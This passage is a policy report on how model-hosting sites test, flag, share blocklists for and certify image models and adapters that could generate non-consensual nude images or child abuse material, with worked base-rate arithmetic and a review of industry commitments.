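The test found several demos that could undress people in pictures. Bouchaud and Faddoul do not report how often its results were right or what it cost to run, so they have shown that automatic testing is possible but not how reliable it is. Cost seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If each test took a minute of computing, 100 machines could test all 2 million of Hugging Face's demos in two weeks, and most of those demos would not need testing because they don't involve pictures.

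The test needs a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as the same person, and any threshold will produce some errors. Nudity detectors can miss a picture that sexualises someone who is still dressed, a kind of picture that some visitors to AI Forensics' decoys had asked for. The test also can't catch a tool that makes fake pictures of a celebrity without a starting photo, because there is no original face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises celebrities.

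### Testing model files

A downloadable model is harder to test because the host must first load it and decide what to ask. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues argue in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) that hosts can't check uploads this way at scale, since Civitai alone reports hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Generating child sexual abuse material to test a model may also be a crime. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report on industry commitments, records Meta's complaint that US law forbids even attempting to create such material for a safety test.

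Suriyakumar and colleagues test adapters without generating pictures. They attach an adapter to its base model, feed in random noise, and record the model's internal activity. A classifier then compares this activity with that of adapters whose training material is known. They developed the method on 1,000 adapters trained on ordinary pictures and 1,000 trained on adult pornography, and report that it also detects adapters trained on child abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The method targets only adapters trained directly on such material, so it can miss harm that arises when users combine two adapters that each look innocent.

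Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, don't even run the model. Their method, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the small tables of numbers that make up an adapter. In the simplest case, the change that an adapter makes to one of the model's tables is

ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a determines when the adapter acts, w what it adds to the picture, and γ how strongly. A standard calculation recovers the direction of w whatever the values of γ and a. Adapters trained on similar subjects have similar directions, so a simple classifier can sort them by subject without a graphics processor.

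Africa and colleagues trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, using no abuse material. The classifier separated the three groups with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising that an adapter draws children is only part of the problem, because harmless adapters, such as one for a picture book, also draw them.

A host that examines a model's weights doesn't have to trust the uploader. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that audits on public model sites rely heavily on user-supplied tags, with little verification. When Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adapters on a large site, only 21% came with a detailed training record.

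### Why most flags can be wrong

A host can't work out from a score such as 0.993 alone how many of its flags will be right, because that also depends on how rare harmful models are. If 0.1% of 3 million models were harmful, and a test caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 32,800 models, of which about 2,850 (9%) would be harmful.

- Harmful models flagged: 3,000 × 0.95 = 2,850
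- Harmless models flagged: 2,997,000 × 0.01 = 29,970
- Share of flags that are right: 2,850 ÷ 32,820 = about 9%

A host that deleted every flagged model would remove more than ten harmless ones for each harmful one. The test is still very useful if people check the flagged models. At ten minutes each, that would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly a year's work for three people, while checking every model would take 500,000 hours.

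The host can reduce this work by testing fewer models or by testing the flagged ones again.

| What the host tests | Harmful models found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million models | 2,850 | 29,970 | 9% | 5,470 |
| The most used 1%, if 0.1% of them are harmful | About 28 | 300 | 9% | 55 |
| 100,000 image adapters, if 2,000 of them are harmful | 1,900 | 980 | 66% | 480 |
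| All models, then a second test of those flagged, with unrelated errors | 2,708 | 300 | 90% | 501 |
| The same, but the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 2,708 | 14,985 | 15% | 2,949 |

Testing only the most used models lets one person finish in under two weeks, but it doesn't make the flags more accurate. It also works poorly when harm is spread across many obscure models. On Civitai, the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads of "Celebrity" models.

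It is better to start with the kinds of model most likely to be harmful. In the image-adapter example, two-thirds of the flagged models are harmful because harmful models are 20 times as common there.

A second test helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two nudity detectors trained on similar pictures may both misclassify the same beach photo, whereas a test of an adapter's weights would probably make different errors. After testing its existing models, the host would mainly have to test new ones. If 100,000 arrived each month, one test would flag about 1,100, slightly more than one full-time employee could check.

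### Who would pay

A published test result is a public good, so each host may wait for another to pay for the test. Suppose a thorough test costs $1,000 and the result is worth $300 to each of ten hosts. The result would be worth $3,000 to them in total, but none would pay for the test alone. The hosts' calculations also leave out the benefit to people the test would protect from abuse.

Outsiders have paid for much of this work. AI Forensics is a non-profit, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, and Suriyakumar and colleagues include staff of Thorn, an American non-profit that fights child sexual abuse. Their methods are public, but the hosts would still have to pay to run them on millions of files. Taxpayers benefit from fewer deepfakes whether or not they use a model marketplace, so public funding for the shared part of this work seems reasonable.

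Hugging Face has made at least one shared tool itself, a free filter that any developer can add to an image-editing demo. The *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* cites new rules in the EU and elsewhere as a reason for making it. The filter scores the wording of each request and is small enough to add almost no cost or delay. Its makers used a version of Grok to write abusive requests as training examples, because several large open models refused.

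The filter scored about 0.92 on F1, which combines precision and recall, in a test on 971 requests, but real requests will differ, according to the model card. The filter has no access to the picture, it was trained mostly on English, and its errors depend on the gender of the person in the request. Every demo that adopted it would have the same faults. Few seem to have done so, since the model card shows only 28 downloads in a month. Making the filter free was evidently not enough to get it widely adopted, and Hugging Face could instead require it for demos that fail a test like AI Forensics'.

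### Shared lists of banned files

To share a verdict about a model, hosts need a way to recognise the file. They usually use a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, so a host can compare each upload with a list of banned hashes in a fraction of a second, without storing the banned files.

Any change to a model's weights changes its hash, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, so a list of hashes misses altered copies. People routinely make such copies with no intent to hide anything, for example by quantizing a model to run on cheaper machines.

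Exact matching still catches repeat uploads of the same file. Civitai keeps its own list of models made to produce child abuse images, checks new uploads against it, and searches its existing collection every day. According to Portnoff and Simpson's report, which covers the year to April 2025, Civitai had blocked 380 attempted uploads and removed 258 models already on the site.

Several companies can use Thorn's list of banned models. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, blocks any model on the list but had never found a match on its paid service. It had nevertheless detected and reported 2,822 prohibited requests by January 2025, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). The customers who made them may have used ordinary models or altered versions of banned ones, or the list may have been short.

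Researchers are developing fingerprints that survive changes to a model. *modelDNA* (2026) samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a language model with 7 billion weights, typically 1% or 2% of the file, and compares the samples with those from other models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that further training made two weight-based fingerprints clearly less similar for some models, while its own method still gave near-perfect matches. Watermarks are an alternative, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that common modifications can make current ones undetectable, and says there is no standard way to compare how durable they are.

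These fingerprints are mostly for language models, and a near-match shows only that two models are related. Thousands of harmless adapters may share a base model with an abusive one, and a developer may have retrained a banned model to make it safe. *Training Leaves Traces* also found that independently trained models can share some of the patterns that fingerprints use. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that false matches could lead to unwarranted accusations against legitimate developers. A near-match is therefore a good reason to test a model, but not to ban it automatically.

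Hosts are not obliged to use a shared list. European law may even discourage it slightly, because a match could give the host knowledge of illegal material, which it would then have to remove. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offers its members lists of abusive images and web addresses. It had more than 200 members in 2025, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*, and its image list has over 2.8 million entries, according to its *Generative AI Model Providers*. Membership is a sensible way to finance a list, but a list of models would do the most good at careless hosts, which are the least likely to join. It would be better to give the list to any host that promised to keep it confidential.

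Mistakes in a shared list affect every host that uses it. If ten hosts use separate tests with the error rates above, and their errors are unrelated, a harmful model gets past at least one host about 40% of the time, and one host is enough for users to get the model. If all ten use the same test, a harmful model gets past them only 5% of the time. But the shared test would also ban 1% of harmless models from all ten sites, which separate tests would almost never do.

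Sharing a list therefore makes the most sense when it is short and people have confirmed each entry, as Thorn has for its model list. Sharing the 29,970 false alarms from the earlier example would do serious harm. Whoever runs such a list should let developers appeal and tell every host when an entry is found to be wrong.

### Industry commitments on child safety

In April 2024, Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, persuaded leading AI companies to adopt a set of child safety principles. The companies promised to test whether their own models can produce child abuse images, to minimise how many of the third-party models they host can do so, and to report their progress.

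Hugging Face helped write the paper that sets out the principles, according to Thorn, but it isn't among the 11 companies that Portnoff and Simpson list as having committed to them.

| Marketplace operator | Committed? | How it reported for the year to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Yes | Answered Thorn's survey and let Thorn list what it had not yet done |
| Google | Yes | Answered the survey and supplied its own reports |
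| Amazon and Microsoft | Yes | Supplied their own reports |
| OpenAI | Yes | Answered the survey, and said it hosts no models from other companies |
| Hugging Face | Not listed | No report |
| Apple | Not listed | No report |

Civitai looks worse than the larger marketplaces because it disclosed more. It admitted that it did not test models before listing them. It had considered running each model on a set of standard prompts and scanning the results, but said it lacked the hardware to do this for the whole site. It expected to launch a trial version in 2025. In October 2025, Thorn's *Safety by Design* still described model sites as "not consistently pre-evaluating uploads".

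Thorn did not audit the companies' answers, and Civitai's figures give some reason for caution. In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking more than 400 uploads of models made for child abuse images, according to Thorn (2025). Its later total of 380 was supposed to cover the whole period since April 2024, so it should not have been lower. Between the two reports, Civitai said it was changing how it tracked these attempts, which may explain the drop, and an auditor could have checked whether it did.

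Companies that lose interest can largely ignore the commitments. Civitai reported no new progress in October 2024, citing other priorities. Thorn has since replaced quarterly reports for some companies with annual reports for those "who choose to participate". A company that doesn't participate or stops reporting risks only bad publicity. Australia's regulator has more leverage over Hugging Face because it can seek fines.

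The commitments have probably still been worthwhile. Because of them, Civitai publicly admitted what it wasn't doing, and the companies' difficulties are useful evidence of what a law could require. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of scalable tests, a lack of standard test sets and legal uncertainty as obstacles to assessing models. Governments could remove the legal uncertainty fairly easily by authorising a few organisations to do the testing.

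Thorn also wants a formal standard that outside auditors could use. It led a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, and in September 2025 the group voted to put its draft to a ballot.

### Licensed certifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that voluntary standards are enough. They propose that governments decide what safety results companies must achieve and license private regulators to ensure that they do. Companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Clark works for Anthropic, which might have to buy such services.

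The government might require that fewer than 1% of the image tools hosted by a model marketplace undress someone when plainly asked to. A certifier could check this by testing a random sample of 300 tools. If 1% of the hosted tools failed, the sample would include at least one failure 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300), so a sample with no failures would be good evidence that the host met the target. The host would pay for the testing and have to fix any failures it found.

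This would solve much of the free-riding problem, because a host couldn't avoid paying by waiting for others to pay. But a host that chooses and pays its own certifier will prefer a lenient one, and certifiers may be lenient to win customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this, so the government would still need enough expertise to notice when a certifier's tests were too easy.

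Some American advocates prefer a voluntary version. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, proposes giving companies that pass an independent check a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. A seal might attract business customers to a cloud catalogue, but people looking for a nudify app won't care about it. Protection from lawsuits is a stronger incentive, but it is riskier. In Hua and Spier's model, liability makes a platform look for harmful sellers, so a host that gained protection by passing a lenient check might do less to find them than before.

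Hadfield and Clark object to industry standards mainly because they leave political choices to private companies. Engineers can write a standard for steamboat boilers by themselves because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about whether a store should ban apps that alter a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini. ISO/IEC 42001, under which Microsoft is certified, doesn't answer such questions. It requires a company to adopt policies and assess its effects on people, but leaves the technical details to the company.

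Large companies also have more influence over what standards require, since they can pay employees to sit on the committees. Even reading the standards is expensive. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them and were not allowed to share them.

The cost of certification could favour large hosts too. A fee of $200,000 a year would be about 0.13% of Hugging Face's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a site that earns $500,000. Governments could set fees according to size or pay for small hosts' tests. Either would be better than exempting small hosts, which could then distribute banned models. Hosts abroad could still ignore the requirement unless payment companies or internet providers refused to deal with uncertified sites.

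Competing certifiers might make fewer shared mistakes than a single list, as long as they don't all use the same test. For example, if they all bought the same test pictures of light-skinned people, they would all pass the eight face-swap apps whose filters failed only on dark skin. A government that licenses certifiers could guard against this by keeping its own test pictures and checking whether certified hosts pass on those too.
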